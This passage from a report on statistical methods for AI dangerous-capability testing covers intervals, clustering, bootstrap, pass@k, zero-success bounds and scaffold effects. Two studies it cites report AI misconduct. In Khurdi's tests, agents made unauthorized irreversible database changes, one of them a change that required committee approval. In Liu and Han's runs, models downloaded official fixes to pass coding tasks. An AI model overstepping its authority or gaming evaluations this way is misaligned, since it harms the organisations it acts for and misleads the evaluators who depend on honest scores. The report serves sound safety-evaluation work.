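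| Method | 95% interval for 10 of 40 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12% to 38% | Too narrow on small tests, especially near 0 or 100% |
| Wilson | 14% to 40% | Approximate, and only for independent right-or-wrong items |
| Clopper-Pearson | 13% to 41% | Usually wider than necessary |
| Beta posterior | 14% to 40% | Depends on the prior, though not much with 40 items |

The normal interval is about two points too low at both ends. A safety argument usually depends on the upper end, so this error makes the model look slightly safer than it should. Because Meta's score is a pass@10, all four intervals describe the share of similar challenges that CWM would solve at least once in ten attempts.

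Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson or the Beta posterior, and the two work about equally well for a single pass rate. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) takes a non-Bayesian approach overall but counts one of its own interval recommendations as evidence for Bayesian methods. The Bayesian approach is also easier to extend. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) replaces the Beta distribution with the Dirichlet, which handles more than two categories and so gives intervals for answers graded on a scale. That would suit a biology test on which a half-correct protocol earns partial credit.

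None of the three alternatives to the normal interval can directly handle several attempts per item, because the attempts on one item are related. Survey statisticians have a workaround. They replace $n$ with an effective sample size, the number of independent items that would give the same standard error:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{\text{SE}^2}.$$

In the example with ten attempts at each of 40 items, this comes to 54. Putting 54 into Wilson's formula with a score of 30% gives an interval of 19% to 43%.

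### Items that come in groups

So far we have treated the items as independent draws. Real tests often contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one experiment or several versions of one hacking challenge. If a model understands the experiment, it will probably get most of those questions right, so ten such questions give less information about the model than ten unrelated ones.

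With $m$ items per group, the variance of the score grows by a factor known as the design effect,

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between items in the same group. If $\rho$ is 0, grouping doesn't matter. If $\rho$ is 1, each group counts as a single item. When the results are already in, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the extra variance from how similar the results within each group turn out to be. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On another reading test, RACE-H, it was only 10% larger.

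Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of reusing templates on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template appears many times with different details. The standard deviation of the score across random selections of 100 problems rose from 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template to 9.2 points when the problems were ten versions each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals stayed the same width, and their coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

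The correlation between problems from the same template was about 0.74. By the formula, 100 problems from ten templates therefore give only as much information as about 13 independent ones. The correlation between software tasks from the same code repository was much lower, about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two repositories still gave only as much information as about 26 tasks chosen at random.

Dangerous-capability tests have the same structure. Meta's native code exploitation test has 12 templates, each able to produce many challenges with different memory layouts. Meta cautiously counted these as 12 items. Ten versions of each would have made 120 items, but with a correlation as high as the one Qiu found, they would provide only as much information as about 16 independent items.

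Another of Meta's tests is harder to judge. Its 400 multiple-choice questions are based on 60 laboratory protocols for 15 low-risk organisms that stand in for dangerous ones. CWM scored 43.6%, with an interval of plus or minus 4.7 points from a method that treats the questions as independent. A correlation of 0.1 between questions on the same protocol, for example, would widen this to about 5.9 points. The same correlation between all questions on the same organism would widen it to about 8.9, because each organism has around 27 questions.

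### Resampling whole groups

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by simulating repeats of the study. A computer draws a new test of the same size from the results, with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the score, repeats this a thousand times or more, and uses the spread of the scores to set the interval. For grouped data, the computer has to draw whole groups instead of single items, a method called the cluster bootstrap.

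In *CLAWSBENCH*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) used one on office tasks such as email and scheduling. They ran each of 20 tasks five times and grouped the attempts by task. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 63% of the time, with an interval of 42% to 82%. Treating the 100 attempts as independent would have given a normal-approximation interval of 54% to 72%, less than half as wide.

Results can be grouped at several levels, and an interval that ignores one of them can be badly wrong. D'Oro and colleagues built a benchmark with apps, scenarios within each app, configurations of each scenario (such as different data or a different starting screen) and repeated attempts at each configuration. They simulated results based on real evaluation data and computed 95% intervals in three ways.

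| What the bootstrap resampled | Actual coverage |
|---|---|
| Attempts only | 17% |
| Attempts and configurations | 56% |
| Attempts, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

Resampling only the attempts would give an interval that misses the true value five times out of six. Even the 95% figure applies only to those 15 apps, because D'Oro and colleagues never resample the apps. A claim about phone apps in general would need a wider interval.

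They found a similar failure at the lowest level. With three attempts at a single configuration, the normal interval contained the true value just 25% of the time. The agents nearly always passed or failed all three attempts, so the interval usually had no width. The Wilson interval's coverage stayed close to 95%.

The cluster bootstrap needs a reasonable number of groups to be reliable. On the GSM-Symbolic problems, Qiu found coverage of 97% with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. On the software tasks, coverage fell from 91% with eight repositories to 53% with two. With one repository it was zero, because every resample drew that same repository. Cybench, with four competitions, is in the range where this method becomes unreliable.

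Qiu proposes estimating $\rho$ from earlier results and widening the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98% on the grouped mathematics problems. For the software tasks, the public results of ten earlier systems were enough to predict the typical increase in spread to within 3%, as long as the new test drew on at least two repositories. A developer that keeps item-level results from its previous models could do the same for a small hacking test.

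The correction worked less well for pass@16, where coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with 10. Tests that report pass@10, like Meta's, may have the same problem.

### Meta's multilevel bootstrap

Meta used a two-level bootstrap for its biology scores. On the pathogen test, which has 100 questions that CWM answered seven times each, it works like this:

1. Draw 100 questions at random from the 100, with replacement. A typical draw includes about 63 different questions.
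2. For each question drawn, draw seven of its seven scores, again with replacement.
3. Average the scores for each question, then average across questions.
4. Repeat 1,000 times. The 95% interval is the overall score plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the 1,000 averages, or the range containing the middle 95% of them.

This gave 31.2% plus or minus 7.8 points. The procedure redraws both the questions and the answers, so the interval is for generalized accuracy, which is the right target for Meta's argument. The procedure counts a small part of the within-item variation twice, because that part is already in the differences between question averages. With seven attempts per question, this makes the interval only a few percent too wide.

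Meta warns that the interval combines uncertainty from the limited number of questions with uncertainty from variation in the model's answers. The variance formula can roughly separate the two. If each answer was scored right or wrong, the published figures imply a between-item variance of about 0.14 and a within-item variance of about 0.08, close to the values in the earlier example. A single run would have given an interval of about plus or minus 9 points, and even an unlimited number of runs would have given about plus or minus 7. As a measure of CWM's accuracy on these 100 questions alone, the seven runs give an interval of about plus or minus 2 points.

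So Meta had already gained most of the precision available from repeating the test. To halve the interval, it would have needed roughly 400 questions from experts who know how to work with dangerous pathogens.

### Hierarchical models

The methods so far use only one model's results. Keller and colleagues also tried a generalized linear mixed model, which analyses many AI models together. In a simple version, the chance that model $m$ answers item $i$ correctly depends on the model's ability $a_m$ and the item's difficulty $d_i$:

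$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = a_m - d_i.$$

The question difficulties follow a bell curve, and the analysis estimates its width from the data. Every model's answers help show how hard each question is, so the tester gets more information from the same questions.

Keller and colleagues applied the approach to 22 leading models on three public tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averaging, but its intervals were narrower.

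The analysis also separates variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. In NIST's example, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks. On word problems about a table of penguins, the models tended to get a given question consistently right or consistently wrong. On a task about logical fallacies, they were more likely to change their answers from one attempt to the next. A tester who wants a more precise estimate should therefore favor new questions for the penguin task and repeated attempts for the fallacy task.

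The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The simple version assumes that an item that is hard for one model is hard for all of them, which is false if one model refuses certain questions or was trained on some of the answers. It also assumes that item difficulties follow a bell curve, which is doubtful for agent tasks, where models often succeed every time or never. NIST notes that there are some ways to check the assumptions of statistical mixed models, but with 12 items these checks are unlikely to detect a violation. The method also requires item-level results from several models, which outsiders rarely have.

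AISI's *HiBayES* is a software package for Bayesian models of this general kind. AISI built it because a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to solve, which keeps datasets small. Its models can have many layers, such as repeated attempts within questions, questions within subject areas, and subject areas within an overall ability.

The main benefit of a hierarchical model is partial pooling. The model estimates each group's rate as a compromise between the group's own results and the overall pattern, and pulls the smallest groups furthest towards that pattern. This is useful for results like Meta's on Cybench, where Qwen3-Coder solved one of 18 medium challenges (5.6%) and one of eight hard ones (12.5%). The Wilson intervals are 1% to 26% and 2% to 47%, so chance alone could explain the difference, without Meta's suggestion that some hard challenges may suit a model better than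 some medium ones.

AISI tried the package on one AI model across several benchmarks, on two AI models across subject areas, and on the effect of reasoning effort in GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks. Most GAIA tasks were either always or never solved, which doesn't suit a standard statistical model that assumes one success rate per group. A beta-binomial model, which lets the rate vary between tasks within a group, fitted better.

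In safety testing, partial pooling can hide a dangerous ability. Suppose a model is mediocre at hacking in general but really is excellent at breaking encryption, and the test has only six encryption challenges. The analysis will treat some of its high encryption score as luck and pull the estimate down towards the model's average. This is sensible if most such scores are luck, but here it would understate the one ability that matters. Testers who use partial pooling should therefore also publish the raw counts for each group.

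The prior also matters more than it does for a single pass rate. With only three or four groups, the data contain little information about how much the groups differ, so the prior largely determines how strongly the analysis pulls their estimates together. A tester can check the prior's effect by rerunning the analysis with a different reasonable prior and seeing whether the upper end of the interval changes.

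## Rare successes and zero successes

The methods in the previous section mostly estimate an average success rate. The average can be the wrong summary when a single success is enough to cause harm. For example, a hacker who gets into a hospital's network on the seventh try has the same access as one who gets in on the first.

### Mean, maximum and pass@k

The mean is still the right summary when harm adds up across attempts. If criminals use a model once against each of 1,000 similar companies and it succeeds 5% of the time, they will break into about 50, and doubling the success rate would double the number of victims. The mean also fits attacks that allow only one try, because a failed break-in can alert the defenders. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model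 could therefore fail seven times out of ten without consequences, which a real intruder might not be able to do.

The maximum, or best result in any attempt, can show that something is possible. If a model writes a working exploit in one of ten attempts, that exploit works despite the nine failures. But the maximum doesn't show how much effort an attacker would need.

Pass@k puts a number on the effort. It is the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts. Meta chose pass@10 for its hacking tests because attackers get several opportunities and a challenge often has more than one solution. If a model solves an item with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails all $k$ of them with probability $(1-p)^k$. So

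$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A 5% chance per attempt becomes 40% in ten attempts and 99.4% in a hundred.

This formula applies to one item at a time, and using it on a test's average success rate can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose two models average 5% on a 40-item test. One solves the same two items every time and never solves the others, so its pass@10 is still 5%. The other has a 5% chance of solving each item on each attempt, so its pass@10 is 40%.

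### Estimating pass@k

A tester doesn't know $p$, and using the observed success rate in its place in the formula gives consistent underestimates, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). With a true rate of 5% and 20 attempts, for example, the estimate of pass@10 would average 34%, while the true value is 40%.

The same paper gives an unbiased estimator, meaning one that is right on average. The tester makes $n$ attempts at an item, where $n$ is at least $k$, counts the $c$ successes and computes

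$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ attempts, chosen from the $n$, that contain only failures. Any set of $k$ attempts has a $(1-p)^k$ chance of containing only failures, so the fraction averages $(1-p)^k$ too. If one of 20 attempts succeeds, half of the possible sets of ten include it, so the estimate of pass@10 is 50%. A test's score is the average of these estimates over its items.

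*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists two conditions for using the estimator: the attempts must be independent, and $n$ should be reasonably large compared with $k$. Meta's tests meet the second condition poorly because Meta reported pass@10 from ten attempts, so the estimate for each challenge could only be 0 or 1. On a challenge with a 5% success rate, that estimate has a standard deviation of 49 percentage points. Making 20 attempts would have reduced it to 32.

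### Equal effort

A model's best score can only stay the same or rise as a tester adds attempts. If the model's scores follow a bell curve, the best of five attempts will average about 1.2 standard deviations above its mean, and the best of ten about 1.5.

AISI's graph of progress through The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack, shows the range from each model's worst attempt to its best. At the full budget of 100 million tokens, that range comes from ten attempts by Claude Mythos Preview and five by Claude Opus 4.5. If the two models were equally able, with a standard deviation of four steps between attempts, Mythos Preview's best result would still be about 1.5 steps higher on average because it had more attempts. AISI's main comparison uses the mean number of steps, which doesn't tend to rise with more attempts.

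A tester with ten attempts from one model and five from another can compare their best scores fairly by averaging the first model's best score over all 252 ways to choose five of its ten attempts. This average is an unbiased estimate of that model's expected best score in five attempts. Bootstrapping the maximum works poorly because no resample can contain a better score than the best one observed.

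The length of the attempts matters as well as their number. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the ten short attempts raised the share of questions solved from 42% to 61%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software test, they raised it only from 67% to 70%. Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one on two of the five tests. So two developers' pass@10 figures are comparable only if the attempts had similar token budgets.

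### Recognising a success

Pass@k counts a success even if the attacker has no way of telling it from the failures. D'Oro and colleagues point out that the measure was designed for writing code, where a tester can run every candidate program and keep the one that works. Hacking is similar, because intruders know when they have gained access. Biology is often different, because someone with ten laboratory protocols, one of them correct, may need weeks to test each one. If they have time to try only one and choose at random, their chance of success is the mean success rate, not pass@10.

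McFadyen and colleagues measured how much feedback helps when models can submit answers repeatedly within one attempt. In one condition the software reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25 points with feedback and by 9 points without it. The 9-point figure overstates the gain, because a correct answer counted even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one.

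D'Oro and colleagues also object to pass@k for agents. They prove that on a test that always starts from the same state and responds the same way, a model's pass@k equals the expected success rate of a script that blindly replays one of the model's successful attempts. Their script scored 71.1% on OSWorld, a test of desktop tasks, against 70.6% for the model it copied. On their own test, where the starting state varies, the script scored 6.9% against the model's 45.7%.

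This is a good reason not to judge an office assistant by pass@k, but it is less persuasive for hacking, because an attacker who finds one working exploit can try replaying it on every machine that runs the same software.

### What a zero rules out

CWM and the three models Meta compared it with all failed to compromise any of the ten Hack The Box machines, with ten attempts at each. Suppose a model could compromise a share $q$ of similar machines, given ten attempts at each. The chance that a random ten would include none of those machines is $(1-q)^{10}$. This falls to 5% when

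$$q = 1-0.05^{1/10} \approx 26\%.$$

That is the one-sided 95% upper bound, calculated by a method that puts the bound above the true share in at least 95% of repetitions. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval would reach 31%, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side. So Meta's result is compatible with a model that could break into a quarter of such machines.

Counting all 100 attempts as independent would lower the bound to 3%, but that bound would be wrong for new machines. For example, if the model can always break into 20% of machines and never into the rest, a test of ten machines has an 11% chance of including none of the vulnerable ones. The model would then fail all 100 attempts, or all 1,000 if the tester kept going. Pooling the four models' results as if they covered 40 machines would be wrong for the same reason, because all four models attacked the same ten.

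If the attempts were independent, 3% is a valid upper bound on the model's average success rate per attempt across these ten machines. For any one machine, ten failures give an upper bound of 26% per attempt. At that rate, another ten attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

For larger samples, the 95% upper bound after $n$ independent trials with no success is roughly $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

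| Independent trials, no successes | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The rule errs on the cautious side, and by a lot when $n$ is below about 20. The exact formula takes hardly more work.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the last row to show that 299 clean trials are enough to rule out a 1% rate of harmful output. She also calculates how much a clean result should change the beliefs of a tester who thinks a model is equally likely to produce harmful output on 1% of prompts or on 0.5%. After 520 prompts with no harm, the odds are about 14 to 1 in favor of the lower rate. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the odds after the same result are only 1.3 to 1.

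Kaur concludes that for the rarest harms, testers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for methods that better separate safe models from unsafe ones. In her hypothetical example, a skilled team would draw out the harmful behavior 90% of the time from a dangerous model and 10% of the time from an acceptable one. If that team fails once, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of nine. At a harm rate of 0.1%, an ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to shift the odds as much. Nobody knows those two percentages for a real team, so the team would have to measure them on models whose abilities are already known.

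### What a single clean run misses

Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, measured how often one clean run hides a real problem. He gave nine models 20 customer-service and IT tasks in simulated business software. A program compared the database before and after each run to find irreversible changes the model had no authority to make. Nobody asked the models to do harm, so this was not a dangerous-capability evaluation, but a developer who tries a dangerous task only once can miss a capability for the same statistical reason.

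No model caused damage on every run of any task. In the development phase, Khurdi found 13 combinations of model and task that sometimes led to damage. On average, a single run of one of these had an 80% chance of showing no damage. The most capable model he tested, Claude Opus 4.6, caused damage on only one task, by making a change that needed a committee's approval. It did so in 5 of 32 runs, or 16%. At that rate, a tester would need 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once.

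The 80% depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Khurdi designed them so that damage would happen sometimes but not always, and calibrated them on the same models that supplied the 13 combinations. The figure was 57.5% on three held-out models, but that came from only five combinations. All runs used one software environment and one temperature setting.

There is also a bias in the other direction. The development models had eight runs per task, and a combination counted only if at least one of those runs caused damage. A combination with a true damage rate of 5% would usually be left out, and if it was counted, its observed rate would be at least 12.5%. Including the omitted combinations would raise the average miss rate.

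None of the five combinations from the held-back models caused damage every time, but Khurdi cautions that, by the exact formula, up to 45% of all such combinations still could.

### Certifying a multi-step task

A complete attack has many steps, so a tester may never see one succeed from start to finish. The tester can instead test each step separately, starting the agent from a state in which the earlier steps are already complete. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask what it proves if the agent fails all of these tests.

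The answer depends on what a failure costs the agent. Let a task have $m$ steps, each with a small success probability $p$, and let the agent make up to $B$ attempts at individual steps. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs an unbroken run of $m$ successes, and its chance of finishing is approximately

$$Bp^m.$$

If it keeps the steps it has completed, it needs only $m$ successes anywhere among its $B$ attempts, and the chance is approximately

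$$\frac{(Bp)^m}{m!}.$$

For $m = 4$, doubling the number of attempts doubles the first probability but multiplies the second by 16.

They applied this to a published test of Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, in which both models failed all ten tries at each of the four steps in one task. Each model's forty failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8% per step, at 97.5% confidence. If a failure erases all progress, a developer could use this result to certify that the model has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts, according to a simple formula, or 185, according to a more exact computer calculation. If the model keeps its progress, the developer could certify this for only ten attempts.

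Ten is not much for a four-step task. It is probably also the more relevant figure for hacking, since intruders try to keep the access they gain.

Both figures also rest on assumptions that can't be checked from the test results. The agent must go through the steps in order, with no shortcut or alternative route. Its chance of success at each step must also never be higher than in the test, whatever happened earlier in the attack. An agent that learns from its failures would break that second assumption.

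A hidden cause that affects several steps at once would have the same effect. Suppose that in 5% of attacks the agent happens to choose a plan that makes every step work, and in the rest it fails every step. Separate tests of two steps would each give a success rate of 5%. Multiplying these rates would give 0.25% for the whole attack, but the true rate is 5%.

### Partial credit

Partial credit scores each intermediate step, so testers can learn from failed attempts. Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, but it completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, which distinguishes it from a model that fails at the first step.

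Step results can also help estimate a success rate that is too low to measure directly. If a task has four steps and the model succeeds at each 30% of the time, it will complete the whole task in 0.8% of attempts. There is a 44% chance that 100 full attempts will produce no successes. Measuring the success rate at each step over 100 attempts and multiplying the four rates together would give an estimate with a standard error of less than a third of the true rate.

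But the product can be biased. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, using ten multi-step tasks, mostly from the GAIA benchmark. They made 100 full attempts at each task and took 100 samples of each step. When a full attempt counted only if the agent got every step right in the set order, the step-based interval did not contain the true rate on one task. When they graded only the final answer, this happened on seven tasks, and the step-based estimates were consistently too low. Agents sometimes reached the right answer by another route. Since an attacker cares only about the final result, this error makes a model look safer than it is.

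Partial credit can also make a model look more capable than it is. Meta's models completed between 41% and 54% of the steps on the Hack The Box machines, but these figures are from the best of ten attempts on each machine. When a model failed a step, Meta gave it the answer so it could try the next one. This is a sensible way to test the later steps, but it doesn't show how far a model would get by itself. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest average, yet it solved the fewest Cybench challenges.

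Without such help, an agent may never reach the step that testers care about. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) describes a security test in which Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at reusing information it had found earlier. The step scores showed that it had mostly failed to reach the point where it had anything to reuse.

The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested never finished Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-network sections, so AISI cautioned that the result didn't necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

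## Prompts, scaffolds and machine settings

Before the first run, a tester decides how to word the task, which tools the model gets, how long it may work and how much memory its virtual machine has. Each of these decisions can raise or lower the score of every run, so repeating the test doesn't average out the effect.

### Wording and answer order

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge and the source of Meta's 1,273 biology questions. In *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) gave WMDP questions to JEV, a commercial model that picks an answer in one step instead of writing text. They asked each biology and cybersecurity question with the answer options in four different orders and, as a control, four times with exactly the same prompt.

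| Questions | Answer changed across four orders | Answer changed across four identical prompts | Spread in total accuracy across orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber (1,987) | 37.4% | 9.2% | 0.8 points |
| WMDP-Bio (1,273) | 10.6% | 2.4% | 1.3 points |

Reordering changed more than a third of the cyber answers but had little effect on the total score, because the gains and losses largely cancelled over 1,987 questions. They would cancel less completely on a small test. If the spread shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, as chance variation does, 0.8 points on this test would become about 6 points on a 40-question test.

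Other changes shift the whole score, regardless of how many questions the test has. The standard prompt listed the answer options in two places. Removing one list lowered JEV's score on WMDP-Cyber by 2.0 points, and removing the other lowered it by 4.7.

There is less evidence on rewording hazardous questions. JEV scored 85.2% on the original biology questions and 80.1% on a paraphrased version, but that version has only 811 questions, so some of the 5-point gap may come from the choice of questions. *Say It Another Way* (2025) tested paraphrases of MMLU, a general knowledge test, on the model Gemma3-12B. One kind of rewording cut the model's accuracy in abstract algebra by nearly 12%, and another raised it in econometrics by 5.6%. These results stand out among several subjects and kinds of rewording, so the usual effect is probably smaller.

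The six system prompts that Meta tried on its pathogen test also produced scores spanning about 5 points. How much of that spread is due to the prompts depends on how many times Meta ran each one. Given the within-item variance estimated earlier for this test, six equally good prompts would typically differ by about 7 points from best to worst with one run each, and by 2.7 points with seven runs each.

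The best comparison for hacking agents comes from a joint exercise by government AI institutes, described in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The institutes tested two openly released models on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier hacking challenges, with ten attempts per challenge for each of three prompts.

| Model and test | Original prompt | Prompt asking for chain-of-thought reasoning | Prompt with one worked example |
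|---|---|---|---|
| Model E, Intercode | 67.5% | 62.0% | 62.8% |
| Model F, Intercode | 56.5% | 55.6% | 50.8% |
| Model E, Cybench | 10.5% | 9.0% | 10.0% |

The drops of 5 or 6 points on Intercode are probably real for those 79 challenges, since averaging ten runs leaves a standard error of at most about 2.5 points in the difference between two prompts. Yet the institutes' statistical model, fitted to all the results together, showed no significant effect of the prompt, possibly because it estimated an average effect and the prompts made little difference on Cybench. *PentestEval* (2025), a test of the separate stages of a break-in, also found limited sensitivity to prompts. Paraphrasing each prompt once changed some of the measures but not the main conclusions.

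### Multiple choice or open-ended

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models the same questions with and without answer options. With options, the models scored 9.2 points higher on MMLU, 4.8 points lower on a test of social bias, and 19.6 points lower on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while an AI model judged the open-ended ones, so the gaps include any difference between the graders.

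Apart from MMLU, which served as a comparison, these tests measure how well a model behaves, not whether it could help an attacker. The MMLU result is the most relevant to dangerous-capability tests, because a model can often eliminate wrong options in a multiple-choice question without knowing the answer. Gringras also cites earlier work in which accuracy fell by about 25 points when the options were removed. Someone growing a virus would not have a list of options to give the model, so a multiple-choice biology score may overstate how much the model would help.

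A scaffold can change a question's format without the tester noticing. In Gringras's main experiment, with six models and 60,112 scored answers, a "map-reduce" scaffold split each question into parts for several copies of the model and then combined their answers. Most of the copies did not receive the answer options. This scaffold lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points, while two others had average effects of less than 2 points. Its effect also varied widely between models. On the sycophancy questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

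### How much the scaffold matters

Researchers disagree about how much scaffolds, which many papers call harnesses, affect scores on ordinary coding tasks. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three scaffolds. One, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model little more than a command line, while Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with long system prompts and many tools. Liu and Han also reran many of the model-scaffold combinations without changing anything, which most earlier studies hadn't done.

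Switching scaffolds changed the result on a median of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. Switching models changed the result on 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between scaffolds. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points.

In October, *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) reported on an earlier version of the study, which ran the larger set with only two models. That version, too, found Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent equivalent within 5 points, while OpenCode did worse. Dickson also describes a Berkeley study in which the choice of scaffold changed pass rates by only a few points.

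Other results are similar. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found differences of 0 to 8 points between three scaffolds on 50 tasks, nearly all within the noise. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), where agents organise scattered information, the average effect of a scaffold ranged from −0.7 to +0.6 points, while the models' averages spanned 27.2 points.

But Liu and Han also cite studies with gaps of 23.8 points among six scaffolds and 27.4 points among five. In the second study, one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a complete one. So at least some of the 27.4-point gap may reflect how carefully the researchers connected each scaffold.

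The gap between the best and worst scaffolds also includes noise, and it grows with the number of scaffolds compared. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared seven scaffolds on 274 tasks, and one model's share of tasks with full marks was 6.2 percentage points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst. If the run-to-run standard deviation were 2 points, seven equally good scaffolds would show an average gap of 5.4 points.

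Some combinations of model and scaffold do work badly. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of coding requests, each building on the last, and compared three scaffolds with mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3-Flash did clearly worse in all three, by up to 29 points, and it broke working code more often when it had more tools. The other three models' scores mostly differed by no more than 5 points. Liu and Han found that Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds they tested, and they traced part of the problem to a limit on the length of a single response. When the model hit the limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue and OpenCode didn't. 33 of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way failed. On the hardest tasks, though, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

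The studies therefore conflict less than it appears from their headline numbers. Competent scaffolds usually perform about equally well, but one that suits a model poorly can lower its score by tens of points, and testers can't predict a bad match from results with other models. Models trained for one scaffold may be especially vulnerable. Liu and Han cite a study in which such models lost as much as 29 points in a different scaffold, which is a concern for outside evaluators who use their own software.

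Direct evidence from hacking tests is limited. Only six of the 50 tasks that Vats and Golev used were on security. One scaffold solved 8% of these and the other two each solved 17%, but with two models and one attempt per task, each scaffold had only 12 attempts, so these figures represent one success and two successes. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a much larger cybersecurity test, describes one way scaffolds could produce a real difference in scores. OpenHands reads whole files where other scaffolds search for the relevant lines, so it fills the model's context window sooner and leaves less room to explore the program.

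A scaffold can also inflate a score by letting the model find the answers. When Liu and Han allowed internet access in early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs. When Cursor, which makes coding software, blocked ways to find the answers on SWE-bench Pro, scores fell by 14.1 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 20.7 for Cursor's own Composer 2.5, but by less than a point for Opus 4.6. Cybench has the same weakness, because people often publish solutions to competition challenges.

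### Token and time limits

The share of failed attempts that ran into a limit can be a misleading guide to whether the limit is too low. In the joint exercise, Model E hit the limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. Doubling the limit produced almost no additional successes, because the model was mostly repeating itself.

A better check is to plot the success rate against the budget and see where it levels off. Seah and colleagues found that it levelled off before one million tokens for both models, although they warn that stronger models may need more. Meta set its 15-minute limit similarly, after seeing that its models usually succeeded well before then or not at all. That supports the limit for those models with those tools, but a better scaffold might let them make progress for longer. *ExploitBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can exploit software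 flaws, allowed 300 turns. Most models got stuck with widely varying numbers of turns left, so the limit probably didn't stop them.

Settings can also interact. When the institutes removed the Python tool from the scaffold, both models used workarounds, such as running Python from the command line. Their success rates fell only slightly, but on Intercode, Model E used 13 times as many tokens and Model F 120 times as many. With a tight token limit, removing the tool could have lowered success rates much more.

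### Memory, processors and broken tasks

Hardware limits can also affect a score. In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (February 2026), Segato at Anthropic ran the same model and scaffold on the same tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, under six memory and processor settings. The strictest setting shut down any task that exceeded its recommended resources even for a moment, and the most generous had no limit.

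| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strictest setup |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mainly prevented crashes, and most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Resources beyond that amount made new approaches possible. In one statistics task, some models began by installing several large software packages, which worked only if they had enough memory. A model that wrote the calculation from scratch could have used less, so the memory limit affected some models more than others.

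On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, Segato found that scores differed by only 1.5 points between runs with the recommended memory and runs with five times as much. Hacking tasks that involve guessing passwords or feeding a program random inputs probably depend more on computing power, but the experiment didn't include them.

The Terminal-Bench team later used Segato's method to set the limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then chose limits that didn't affect the scores. Each task now has an eight-hour limit, and leading models rarely or never run out of time.

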